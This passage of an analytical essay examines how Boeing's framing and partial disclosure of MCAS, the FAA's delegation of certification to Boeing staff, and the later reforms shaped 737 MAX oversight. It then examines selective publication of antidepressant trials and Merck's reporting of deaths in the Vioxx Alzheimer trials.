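| FAA training group | Boeing had described the original version in June 2015 and did not tell the group about the wider range until after the Lion Air crash |
| Boeing's technical pilots | Nobody has established that they knew before November 2016 |
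| Southwest Airlines | Boeing had shown it two slides on the original version in 2014, and later removed MCAS from the documents it gave airlines |
| Most MAX pilots | Nothing until November 2018 |

Boeing's senior managers for the MAX approved the redesign on the morning of 30 March 2016. At 11:16 that morning, Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot, emailed the training group to ask whether Boeing could remove MCAS from the flight crew manual and training material. He wrote that MCAS was "completely transparent to the flight crew" and worked only "WAY outside" normal flying conditions. The group's official, who didn't know about the redesign, agreed.

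Forkner's wording matched the version Boeing had described in 2015, but not the design his superiors had approved a few hours earlier. The House committee could not determine whether he knew about the change. The two managers who approved it said someone should have told him and his team, but neither was certain anyone had.

In August 2016 the training group provisionally set the requirement at Level B, partly because it believed MCAS could activate only in a high-speed wind-up turn. The chief technical pilot noted in an email that this approval assumed no significant changes to the aircraft's systems. On 10 November, as colleagues considered a change to another part of the flight controls, he warned that telling the regulators about a new difference would be "a huge threat" to the Level B decision.

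Five days later, in a simulator, he found MCAS operating at low speed. He wrote to a colleague that it was now active down to Mach 0.2, and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told the two of them. The colleague was right by the traditional definition of lying, since the pilot had believed what he said. But the pilot now knew that the FAA was relying on false information he had given it.

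Neither of them corrected it. On 22 November, Boeing returned a draft of the FAA's training report and proposed deleting MCAS from it, saying the system was outside the "normal operating envelope". In January 2017 the chief technical pilot repeated the request and gave the same reason. The FAA published the report that July with a Level B requirement and no mention of MCAS. The manuals for U.S. airlines didn't mention it either.

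Boeing accepted this account in its agreement with the Department of Justice. Forkner was not a party to that agreement, and a jury later acquitted him of fraud.

### What the airworthiness staff could see

The airworthiness staff had heard about the wider speed range but did not necessarily understand the system. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), an international panel of aviation authorities, examined this after the crashes. In its October 2019 report, as quoted by the House committee, the panel found that the FAA "was not completely unaware of MCAS", but that the information was fragmented and went to disconnected groups, which made its implications hard to recognise.

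The panel also found that the certification documents would not have made FAA technical staff aware of key details, including how Boeing had built the system, which signals it relied on and how far it could move the stabiliser. Boeing never updated the certification plans, or some of the accompanying documents, including the preliminary safety assessment, to describe what MCAS now did at low speed. When committee staff asked Teal whose job it was to tell the FAA about a change to MCAS, he replied that the certification plans would have to be updated.

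The FAA and the manufacturer use a document called an issue paper to work through features that need special attention. The MAX had 88 of them. Eight dealt with avionics, four with flight controls and two with software, but none was specifically about MCAS. JATR thought the FAA would probably have required one if its technical staff had fully understood MCAS, because the system used the stabiliser in a new way. It also thought an issue paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail that pilots control with the column.

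Something very similar happened in the crashes. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that the control column became too heavy to move after just two MCAS activations that the pilot did not counter. MCAS activated more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one.

JATR's experts already knew about the crashes when they judged what an issue paper would have revealed, and nobody can test their judgement. The Department of Transportation's inspector general provides more direct evidence that the framing had an effect. He found that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification to Speed Trim that would activate only under limited conditions, and that "as such" it was not an area of emphasis for the FAA and did not receive a more detailed review. This is close to the outcome that the 2013 group had wanted, although by 2016 the outdated documents were also reducing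 scrutiny, and their effect is hard to separate from that of the framing.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA reviewed its own certification of MCAS. Its draft report identified gaps in what Boeing had provided, and concluded that an independent reviewer could not have understood the full system from the safety assessment alone. It also found no "noncompliances", so Boeing's file had apparently met the FAA's requirements despite these gaps.

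### The ten-second result

In November 2012, two Boeing test pilots flew a simulated wind-up turn in which the stabiliser ran away. One of them, with help from a colleague, reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic", because he could not stop the aircraft from flying too fast. The FAA uses that word for failures it expects to cause multiple deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft.

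The engineer who reported the test asked whether training and knowledge of MCAS would make pilots react quickly enough for Boeing to rate the failure as "hazardous". The alternative was to assume that some pilots would not recognise the failure in time, and rate it as "catastrophic". The House committee quotes FAA guidance that no single component's failure should lead to a catastrophic condition. A catastrophic rating would have been difficult to reconcile with that guidance, because MCAS relied on one sensor. Boeing chose the lower rating and kept the single sensor.

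Boeing's documents justified this rating partly by "pilot training to recognize the runaway", and airline pilots do learn to deal with a runaway stabiliser. But the engineer had also asked about pilots' knowledge of MCAS itself, and six months later his colleagues were working on how to avoid extra training.

Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA prepared, reviewed, approved or received copies of them. The committee found no sign that anyone passed the result to the FAA, and Boeing could not find a record of sharing the documents. No rule specifically required Boeing to share them. Teal said he learned about the result only while preparing for his interview with the committee in 2020. His superior Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, had not known about it either.

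One slow reaction in a simulator shows that a professional test pilot could respond too slowly, but it is weak evidence of how often airline pilots would. In its own guidance, the FAA assumed that pilots would recognise a runaway stabiliser and complete the procedure within four seconds, and JATR could find no studies to support the guidance's reaction times. The simulator result might therefore have led the FAA to question its own assumptions as well as Boeing's.

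### Boeing's defence

In September 2020, a senior Boeing lawyer wrote to the committee that the company "did not hide MCAS". According to the lawyer, employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about it over many years, using its name and expressly calling it new. Boeing also said it had told regulators many times about the extension of MCAS to low speeds.

Much of this is correct. The House committee acknowledges that some of the information Boeing gave the FAA described MCAS as new. The presentation at which managers approved the redesign included a plan for FAA pilots to try the new software in a simulator that June and in the air in July. The Department of Justice also accepted that other Boeing employees had told the airworthiness staff about the wider range.

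The FAA's training group may bear some responsibility for what it didn't know. In a court filing, Boeing (2024) pointed out that the judge in its criminal case had found a key witness, the training official whom prosecutors had accused Forkner of deceiving, not credible. One of the judge's reasons was that Boeing staff had briefed the FAA on the full scope of MCAS at meetings that the official was invited to but chose not to attend.

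The lawyer's letter also discussed the 2013 meeting. It said the team had recommended keeping the name MCAS, its manager had agreed, and the matter was closed. This was true, but the letter left out the rest of the recommendation, which was to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim.

A bigger weakness is that the letter answers an accusation of hiding MCAS, which the 2013 group had never proposed to do. Reviewers can know that a system exists, and even that it is new, without knowing that it relies on one sensor or can activate repeatedly. Telling the airworthiness staff about the wider range didn't help the training group, which was deciding what pilots should learn. Boeing later admitted that two of its employees had deliberately kept the wider range from that group, starting in November 2016.

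Boeing's chief executive at the time, Dennis Muilenburg, gave Congress another reason for leaving MCAS out of the manuals. He said pilots needed information that would help them fly the aircraft, and that adding more would not be useful. The committee objected that this didn't match the reasons recorded in 2013, although Boeing could have had both motives. The claim that the information was of no use is harder to defend, because the Indonesian investigators concluded that pilots who didn't know about MCAS might mistake it for Speed Trim, which moves the stabiliser more slowly.

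Even after the Lion Air crash, Boeing was slow to use the name MCAS with pilots. The bulletin it sent out on 6 November 2018 did not mention MCAS, and neither did the emergency order the FAA issued the next day. Boeing explained the system to airlines on 10 November, after they had asked for more information.

### What Boeing got wrong about its own aircraft

Boeing also misjudged the danger, and better disclosure would not necessarily have corrected the mistake. In December 2015 one of its engineers asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor. These sensors sit outside the aircraft near the nose, where birds and airport equipment can hit them. CNN later found that the FAA had received at least 216 reports since 2004 of such sensors failing or needing attention.

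In June 2016 a test pilot noticed that MCAS kept undoing his attempts to trim the aircraft. The same engineer recommended a closer look, and someone asked what would happen if the sensor reading was wrong. A colleague answered that MCAS would shut down immediately, but it did not do so on either of the flights that later crashed. Another engineer thought the repeated activations weren't a safety issue, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", with the stabiliser far out of position. At a meeting on 22 June, participants concluded that no redesign was needed. Boeing later said its experts and pilots had expected crews to manage with well-understood techniques.

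Boeing had assumed that an unwanted MCAS activation would feel like an ordinary runaway stabiliser. But a faulty sensor also set off other warnings. On the Lion Air flight, the control column shook to warn of a stall, and the instruments showed the wrong speed and altitude. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States, found that Boeing had never evaluated how pilots would respond to an MCAS activation and these warnings together.

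Teal told the committee that when he approved MCAS, he did not know that it used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a slow pilot reaction could be catastrophic. He can't have been hiding these things from the FAA. The engineers who thought repeated activation was harmless can't have been hiding a known danger either, although they could have told the FAA that the question had come up. Boeing later acknowledged that the formal certification records did not include their reasoning.

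The evidence of deliberate concealment concerns only the wider speed range. Boeing admits that two technical pilots kept it from the training group. After the first crash, one of them falsely told an FAA official that he had not known about it. Boeing also didn't pass on the ten-second result, which should have mattered to the FAA, but nobody has shown that anyone decided to suppress it.

The framing was deliberate too, but the people who chose it may well have thought it harmless. In 2013 MCAS was a weak system that would hardly ever activate, and its designers believed that pilots could handle it. If they were right, a closer review would have cost money and achieved little. But outside reviews exist partly to catch the mistakes of people who are sure they haven't made any. The framing made such a review less likely, so any mistake the group had made was less likely to be caught. The description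 stayed in use after MCAS had become much more powerful.

### The prosecution

In January 2021, prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. They agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to certain terms. Boeing admitted the facts and agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion, made up of $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the families of those killed and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. The charge covered the deception of the FAA's training group from November 2016, but not the 2013 decision or the design of MCAS. The Department of Justice said that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior management had not facilitated it.

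A jury acquitted Forkner of all four counts of wire fraud in a separate trial. A government lawyer told the court in May 2022 that the case had involved almost all of the same evidence as the charge against Boeing. The acquittal left Boeing's admissions, which concerned a different offense, in place but made them harder to rely on. Boeing argued in 2024 that the government might struggle to corroborate them at trial.

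Whether the deception caused the crashes is also disputed. Boeing accepts that the design of MCAS contributed to the crashes, but does not believe that what its employees told the training group caused them. Prosecutors decided that they could not prove the link beyond reasonable doubt. In October 2022 the judge applied the lower standard in victims' rights law and ruled that the conspiracy had directly and proximately harmed the victims' families.

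In May 2024 the government found that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to set up an adequate anti-fraud programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the plea deal that December. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), prosecutors instead agreed to drop the case. Boeing again admitted the facts, acknowledged they amounted to a crime and promised not to contradict them in public. It also agreed to pay another $243.6 million penalty and $444.5 million to the families, and to spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety.

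The judge dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025, although he disagreed with doing so (Wicho, 2025, *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*). Some of the families asked a federal appeals court to intervene. The court refused on 31 March 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. The Boeing Company*. It held that prosecutors had not violated the families' right to be consulted, and that the victims' rights law gave it no power to review the substance of the dismissal. On 22 May it declined to rehear the case, and its ruling took effect on 18 June.

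## When the applicant's own staff do the checking

Several of the Boeing employees who agreed to the description of MCAS or handled the ten-second simulator result had authority to act for the FAA. Under this system, called delegation, a reviewer lets the applicant's staff make findings on the reviewer's behalf.

In the bridge example, the inspector would ask one of the builder's engineers to sign on her behalf. This is attractive because the engineer has seen the third load test, knows that nobody tested the piers for floods, and can easily ask colleagues about anything odd. But the inspector benefits only if the engineer tells her about any problems, and the engineer may be reluctant to do so because the builder pays the engineer's salary.

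### How the FAA delegates

The FAA has delegated work to industry for more than 50 years, and aviation authorities in other countries do the same. It used to appoint individual engineers, either company employees or independent consultants, and each had a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, which took full effect in 2009. The FAA now authorizes a company, which sets up a unit of its own staff to do the FAA's work. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing appointed and managed about 1,500 of these people, then called authorized representatives and now called unit members. Boeing also paid them.

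Representatives can carry out inspections and tests and determine that part of a design meets the regulations. The FAA meant to hand over low-risk, well-understood work and keep anything safety-critical or new. It reviews some of the representatives' work, issues the final design approval and remains responsible for the result. In practice, manufacturers do most of the checking. In 2018, four U.S. companies approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

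A type certificate approves the design of a whole model, but each finished aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate before delivery. The FAA (2026) describes this second certification as the last stage of production and a confirmation that the aircraft is safe to operate. In practice, the inspector mainly checks whether the aircraft matches its approved design. MCAS was part of the MAX's approved design, so even a perfect inspection of a new MAX in 2018 would have found nothing wrong with MCAS.

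That inspection could have caught a different problem. The approved design included an alert to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but on most MAX aircraft it didn't work. The House committee found that a Boeing representative knew this in 2017 and did not tell the FAA. Boeing kept delivering aircraft that didn't match the approved design.

### What the FAA handed over on the 737 MAX

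In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, about a third. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. JATR, the international panel that reviewed the certification, found that the FAA had at first kept the system safety documents related to MCAS and then delegated them to Boeing.

Certification plans set out how an applicant will show that it meets the rules. The FAA also let Boeing accept about 40% of its own plans from the start, and more later. This did not appear to be common practice, though the panel had not studied other manufacturers exhaustively.

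Boeing described MCAS as an addition to a familiar system, which may have made the handover easier because such additions seem safe to delegate. The House committee also blames a shortage of staff.

### The case for delegation

According to JATR, the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 employees, including 24 engineers, only six of whom were senior. It had two technical staff for each Boeing programme. The FAA would have had to be far larger and more expensive to do the work of 1,500 representatives itself. New FAA engineers would also have had to learn about each system from the people who built it. A representative already understands the system and can raise a problem while it is still cheap to fix.

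The MAX provides some evidence for this. An engineer serving as an authorized representative questioned MCAS's repeated activation and its reliance on a single sensor, two of the system's most dangerous features, before anyone at the FAA is known to have identified them.

Defenders could also point out that U.S. airlines had one passenger death in about 90 million flights from 2010 to 2018. After the MAX crashes, the senior Republicans on the House committee, Sam Graves and Garret Graves, said in a statement published by AJOT, a transport trade journal, that the FAA had followed its certification process. They said the decisions had relied on assumptions that the FAA and Boeing now needed to re-evaluate. If so, FAA engineers might have made the same mistakes if they had done the checking themselves, since they used the same guidance on how quickly pilots react.

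The safety record is good evidence about American aviation as a whole, but weaker evidence about delegation in its current form. It also reflects the work of pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers, and many of the aircraft predated the 2005 programme. Boeing developed the 787 and the 737 MAX under that programme, and regulators grounded both. The House committee accepts that delegation did not cause all of their problems.

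### Pressure and silence

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its representatives about "undue pressure", meaning pressure that could interfere with their work for the FAA. Of those who responded, 39% perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Michael Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, who led the MAX programme, told the House committee that they knew about the survey but did not consider such pressure a significant problem. The figures don't show how many representatives changed a finding because of pressure. But the FAA relies on these representatives to report bad news, so it should worry that more than a quarter of respondents feared the consequences of reporting pressure.

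In a survey of the FAA's safety staff that ended in February 2020, 43% of respondents said the agency did not delegate certification work appropriately. In the branch responsible for certifying aircraft, 54% said so. Only a quarter of the 7,147 staff responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so.

Companies also paid many of the engineers under the older system, so pay alone can't explain what changed. A former Boeing safety engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that engineers used to know they would lose their livelihoods if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check was gone. The FAA can still remove a representative, but it seldom does, and one earlier case took more than three years. A manager at the company can affect a representative's pay much sooner.

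The 2005 programme also put Boeing managers and advisers between representatives and the FAA, partly to reduce the number of questions reaching the agency's experts. JATR found that representatives could contact the FAA only for technical help with its accepted methods, which made it harder for them to raise concerns freely. No rule specifically required them to report concerns. The representative's colleagues explained away his questions about MCAS, and the FAA never heard about them.

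Representatives could also be unsure what the FAA understood. In February 2016 one wrote that some Boeing groups gave the agency detailed test plans while others gave no detail. He described a "crisis in confidence" about what the FAA was accepting and what representatives were agreeing to.

Unions representing FAA staff objected to moving more effort from reviewing designs before approval to auditing them afterwards. In a 2017 report they warned that an audit months or years later was unlikely to find an unsafe feature, and that by then the aircraft would be carrying passengers. The unions had an interest in keeping the work inside the agency, but the MAX soon became an example of the danger they described.

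### The rudder cable

Delegation can't explain one of the most troubling decisions about the MAX, because the FAA's own experts examined the issue and objected. The issue was a cable that ran where fragments of a broken engine could cut it. The cable was connected to the rudder, the movable surface on the tail fin that turns the nose left or right.

The danger was known before the MAX. In 1989 an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart and disabled its controls, and 112 people died in the crash landing. In 1997 the FAA considered the cable on the previous generation of 737. It did not require a change, but it warned Boeing that new or more powerful engines would mean another review, and the MAX had new engines.

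In 2016 the FAA offered Boeing a way to comply without changing the design. At least six of the agency's specialists refused to agree, and their objection led to a formal safety review. A four-member oversight board convened a panel of four engineers and two managers. In January 2017 the panel found that the approach did not meet the minimum level of safety the regulations required, and the board agreed. The responsible manager replied that the deciding authority had considered the recommendations, but that the certification had followed all rules, orders and procedures. The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017.

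The House committee counted at least 18 officials whom FAA management overruled: 13 technical experts, four managers and a pilot. Management had the authority to overrule them, but the committee found no substantive and persuasive answer to the officials' concerns. Much of the committee's account comes from Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer who was a party to the dispute because he sat on the oversight board. The managers may have judged the risk acceptable because the FAA had already allowed the older 737's cable. Even so, replying that the agency had followed procedure did not address the panel's finding that the aircraft was not safe enough.

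The reviewer already had the information needed, so more disclosure by Boeing would not have helped. The committee saw the decision as biased towards Boeing. The decision is better evidence of regulatory capture than most of the MAX story, but it does not show why the managers made it.

Collins testified that in an earlier case, an FAA engineer had proposed enclosing the 787's lithium batteries in a steel container. The agency's managers did not support the idea and left the decision to Boeing's unit, which concluded that the batteries did not need one. After two battery incidents involving fire and smoke in January 2013, the FAA grounded the aircraft and eventually required a steel container vented to the outside.

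### What changed after 2020

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires the FAA to approve new members of a large manufacturer's unit. It also bars the agency from delegating findings on critical design features until the agency has checked the assumptions about how people will respond. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that the law allows larger penalties for companies that put undue pressure on unit members. Boeing had agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases that included allegations of such pressure.

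These powers did not quickly change how unit members felt. In August 2021 the FAA told Boeing that its culture appeared to "hamper" members' open communication with the agency, according to Stars and Stripes (2021). Some members had described conflicts of interest and pressure from other Boeing staff. World of Aviation reported that Boeing referred the findings for internal review and accepted an anonymous survey of all 1,400 members.

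In February 2024 an expert panel required by the 2020 law reported that employees who checked Boeing's aircraft still doubted that they could raise problems without retaliation, according to Koenig (2024), writing for the Associated Press. Boeing had restructured its unit by then. According to a summary by Patient Safety Learning (2024), a British charity, the panel considered the new structure better but found that it still allowed retaliation, particularly through salaries and the ranking that determines who is furloughed. That September, in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both.

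The Department of Transportation's inspector general (DOT OIG) found in a 2021 audit that Boeing's unit was not structured to ensure its members' independence. Two of the audit's 14 recommendations, both addressing weaknesses that mattered in the MAX case, are still listed as open. One is to update the rule for certifying changed versions of existing aircraft, and the other is to improve how the FAA's training group documents approvals and tests.

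The FAA also no longer has to rely only on Boeing's account of its factories. In a 2021 settlement worth about $27.2 million, Boeing agreed to let FAA staff view its production software and the data it uses to assess whether it is ready to build aircraft faster.

For difficult designs, the FAA can convene a technical advisory board. According to a guide from Union College, these boards identify new features whose failure could be catastrophic and check whether the right FAA offices took part. The agency formed one when it recertified the MAX. But keeping work inside the agency does not guarantee independence. Senate Commerce Committee investigators found that, during that recertification, Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's own simulator tests of how pilots react to an MCAS failure.

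### The alternating weeks

The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and, because of production problems, for the 787 in 2022. It began to return that authority on 29 September 2025. The FAA (2025) announced that it and Boeing would issue certificates for some of these aircraft on alternating weeks, which would give its inspectors more time to watch earlier stages of production.

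On 17 July 2026 the FAA said the two sides' findings on production quality had been "comparable" over the previous eight months. From 20 July it let Boeing issue certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said the aim was to be "more collaborative in the decision-making process", not to soften the requirements (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*).

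The comparison could reveal careless inspection of ordinary faults. Suppose each side inspects 150 aircraft that average ten minor faults. If the FAA's inspectors find all 1,500 faults and Boeing's miss a tenth, Boeing reports about 1,350. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so similar totals would be good evidence that Boeing's inspectors were about as thorough as the FAA's. The FAA's announcement did not include the numbers of aircraft or faults.

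Inspectors are much harder to compare on rare faults. Suppose one aircraft in 50 has a serious fault, and Boeing's inspectors catch only half of these while the FAA's catch them all. If each group inspected 150 aircraft, the FAA's inspectors would find three faults on average and Boeing's one or two. About one time in three, Boeing's inspectors would find at least as many as the FAA's by chance.

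The two sides also inspected different aircraft, so similar totals can't show whether they would have found the same faults. We would learn more if both inspected the same aircraft independently. If each side found 20 faults and 16 were the same, each would have caught 80% of what the other found. That would suggest about 25 faults in all, including one that both had missed. The estimate would be too low if both sides used the same checklist and overlooked the same things.

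Matching the FAA is also a limited achievement if the FAA misses faults. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a new Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in mid-air. At the time, the FAA rather than Boeing issued the airworthiness certificate for every new MAX.

We also can't learn much about design approval from the comparison. Boeing's inspectors could agree with the FAA's on every finished aircraft even if Boeing's engineers hesitated to report a problem with a new system. In July 2026 Bedford expected the FAA to certify the MAX 7 that summer and the larger MAX 10 by the end of the year, decisions that depend on evidence other than this comparison.

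The FAA had a reasonable case for returning the final inspection to Boeing. If Boeing and the FAA find much the same faults at that stage, the agency's inspectors may achieve more by watching assembly, where they can see work that is hidden once the aircraft is finished. The FAA says it will continue its inspections and audits.

But Boeing knew during the trial that the FAA was comparing results, and that it could regain its authority if they matched. It now has that authority and is trying to build more aircraft. In May 2026 the FAA backed an increase in MAX production from 42 to 47 a month. Pressure to deliver could make inspections less strict than they were during the trial. The FAA could check for this by continuing to inspect a random sample of finished aircraft itself, without telling Boeing in advance which ones.

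## Drug trials that reviewers and doctors did not see

Selective disclosure means submitting or publishing true results while leaving out others that would change the reviewer's judgement, as the bridge builder did by submitting two good load tests and keeping back the third. Researchers have measured it unusually well in drug trials, because the FDA and doctors judge the same drug from different evidence. The FDA decides whether a company may sell the drug. Doctors then decide whether to prescribe it, and they rely heavily on medical journals, so a company can be open with the FDA and still leave doctors with a misleading picture.

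A drug company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use to support an application. The plan for each trial must state in advance how the company will collect and analyse the data. The company must later report the results by those methods and submit the raw data, which FDA statisticians use to check the analysis. These rules make it hard for the company to leave out a failed trial or to switch afterwards to a measure that makes the drug look better.

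Journal editors have had no comparable record, so they can't tell which studies researchers never submitted. In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal described the worst case of this "file drawer problem", in which journals contain the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, while the 95% that found nothing sit in file drawers. According to *In the Literature* (2009), a review in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, there were few ways to estimate the number of unpublished studies when Rosenthal wrote. The FDA's archive later provided a way to do so.

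### The 74 antidepressant trials

Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had worked as an FDA reviewer, led the best-known study to use that archive. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) draws on the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. Some of the reviews were on the agency's website, and colleagues had obtained paper copies of the others under the Freedom of Information Act. The reviews covered 74 placebo-controlled trials with 12,564 patients in total.

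The team then looked for a journal article on each trial, matching article to trial by details such as dose, number of patients and lead investigator. If they found none, they asked the company, eventually by certified letter with a deadline. They treated the first comparison in each article's results section as its main finding, since few articles named a primary outcome.

The FDA had judged 38 trials positive and 24 negative. It had found the other 12 questionable, typically because the drug failed on the main measure but did well on several secondary ones.

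| FDA's verdict | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive against the FDA's verdict | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read all 51 articles would have seen 48 successes, or 94%. The FDA had seen 38 successes in 74 trials, or 51%.

The 11 articles that conflicted with the FDA's verdict did not follow the methods the companies had registered. Nine left out the disappointing result on the main measure, and the other two gave it less prominence than a better result on another measure. Choosing the main measure after seeing the results is misleading because a trial usually has many measures. If a useless drug is tested on ten unrelated measures, there is a 22% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant benefit by chance.

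Turner and colleagues also compared how well the drugs seemed to work in the FDA's data and in the journals. Their measure was effect size, which is the difference between the average results on drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients' results vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The average was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. On a depression scale with a standard deviation of eight points, those averages equal an advantage over placebo of 2.5 points and 3.3 points. The journal figure was higher for all 12 drugs, by 11% to 69%.

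Unpublished trials account for more than half of the gap. In the FDA's data, the published trials averaged 0.37 and the unpublished ones averaged 0.15. Leaving out the unpublished trials raised the overall average from 0.31 to 0.37, and the way articles reported the published trials raised it further to 0.41.

Each drug beat placebo when the team combined all of that drug's trials, so none of this shows that the drugs were useless. The team also could not tell whether companies had failed to submit articles or journals had rejected them.

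The team counted trials as missing even if they had appeared in articles that covered several trials at once. A later analysis, *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, counted somewhat differently and found that 32 of the 74 trials had no article of their own. Only nine of those were completely unpublished, and the other 23 had appeared in combined articles. These seldom helped readers find unfavorable results. Only 12% of the combined articles examined whether the drug worked better than placebo, and only 5% reached a negative conclusion, always about safety. One trial of the antidepressant duloxetine appeared in 44 combined articles.

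The problem extends well beyond antidepressants. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of the literature, found examples in the treatment of 40 conditions.

### How leaving out failures changes an average

Suppose a drug has a true effect of 0.3. A company runs five trials of 150 patients each, about the typical size in Turner's sample, and gives half the patients a placebo. By chance, the trials produce effects of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Their average is 0.3, the same as the true effect.

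With 150 patients, an effect has to exceed about 0.32 to count as statistically significant, so three of the five trials fail. If only the two successes appear in journals, readers see an average effect of 0.45, which is 50% higher than the true effect. Both articles may be accurate in every detail, so checking them would not reveal the error. More trials of the same size wouldn't correct it if their failures also went unpublished.

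The error also damages later research. A scientist who wants an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.41 needs about 190 patients. If the effect is really 0.31, she needs about 330, and a trial with 190 has only about a 56% chance of detecting it. Patients would have joined a trial that was too small from the start, and its failure might also go unpublished.

### Newer antidepressants

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA's reviews covered 30 trials with 13,747 patients. Again half were positive, and all 15 appeared in journals as positive. Seven of the 15 negative trials (47%) appeared as negative, compared with 11% for the older drugs by the same team's count.

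The gap in effect size also narrowed. The effect size was 0.24 in the FDA's data and 0.29 in the journals, so the journals overstated it by 0.05, compared with 0.10 before. As a share of the FDA's figure, the overstatement fell less sharply, from about a third to about a fifth. When the team included only doses the FDA had clearly approved, the effect size was 0.33 in both sources. But the FDA approves the doses that did well, so this comparison leaves out much of the data that companies had a reason to hide.

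Part of the narrowing may come from larger trials rather than more candid reporting. The newer trials were about three times as large, with a median of 440 patients. Results of large trials vary less by chance, so dropping the worst ones changes the average less.

The eight negative trials that journals did not report openly all involved two drugs, vilazodone and desvenlafaxine. The FDA saw seven trials of vilazodone, but doctors could read articles about only the two that succeeded, not the five that failed. One failed trial of desvenlafaxine was never published, and two others appeared together in a single article with a positive conclusion. That article used a different method of handling patients who dropped out. By the FDA's figures, the two trials were not significant even when combined. The article did report their separate results, on the fifth page of its results section. Journals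 openly reported every trial of the two newest drugs, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, including five that failed.

Even an article that reports a negative result can have a misleading summary. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* followed 105 antidepressant trials, of which 52 had failed or given a questionable result. Journals published only 25 of the 52, ten of them as successes. The other 15 were reported as negative, but five of their summaries concluded that the treatment worked. A doctor who read only the summaries could therefore have learned of a failure from just ten articles.

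The FDA had the results of all these trials and still approved the drugs, but the missing articles misled doctors about that decision. In two other cases, the agency itself was poorly informed.

### Deaths in the Vioxx trials

Merck sold the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx until 2004, when it withdrew the drug because of heart attacks and strokes. Merck had also run trials to test whether Vioxx could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) uses documents from lawsuits to trace what Merck knew about deaths in two of these trials and what it told others.

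Merck could count the deaths in two ways. An intention-to-treat analysis includes all patients in the group the trial assigned them to, even if they have stopped taking the pills. An on-treatment analysis includes only deaths while patients are taking the pills or soon afterwards. The on-treatment analysis can be better at detecting harm that occurs only while the drug is in the body. But if a drug makes people ill, and they stop taking it and die a month later, the on-treatment analysis will miss their deaths.

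In an internal memo on 8 April 2001, a Merck statistician reported that patients on Vioxx had died at about three times the rate of those on placebo in an intention-to-treat analysis. In July Merck sent the FDA a safety report showing a much smaller difference, and concluded that the deaths did not reveal a specific increased risk.

| Count | Deaths on Vioxx | Deaths on placebo | Who had it |
|---|---|---|---|
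| Merck's internal memo, April 2001 | 34 | 12 | Merck. The FDA received intention-to-treat data in 2003 |
| Safety report, July 2001 | 29 | 17 | Merck and the FDA |
| Two journal articles, 2004 and 2005 | 50 | 22 | Any reader who added up the figures |
| Kronmal's analysis of the complete data | 57 | 29 | The parties to the lawsuits, then readers in 2008 |

The first two counts both total 46 deaths, but some of the deaths differ. In the larger trial, the July report had six fewer Vioxx deaths than the April memo and the same number of placebo deaths. It apparently excluded patients who had died more than 14 days after stopping treatment. In the smaller trial, the report also covered the three months after the trial ended, which added one Vioxx death and five placebo deaths. Someone could defend either choice on its own, but together they cut the apparent risk of death on Vioxx from nearly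 three times that on placebo to less than twice.

The FDA still noticed a problem, and on 5 December 2001 it asked Merck whether the trials' safety board and ethics committees knew about the excess deaths and had commented on the ethics of continuing the larger trial. Merck replied that there was no safety board and that it had not informed the ethics committees because it did not believe there was a safety issue. It called the differences small and most consistent with chance.

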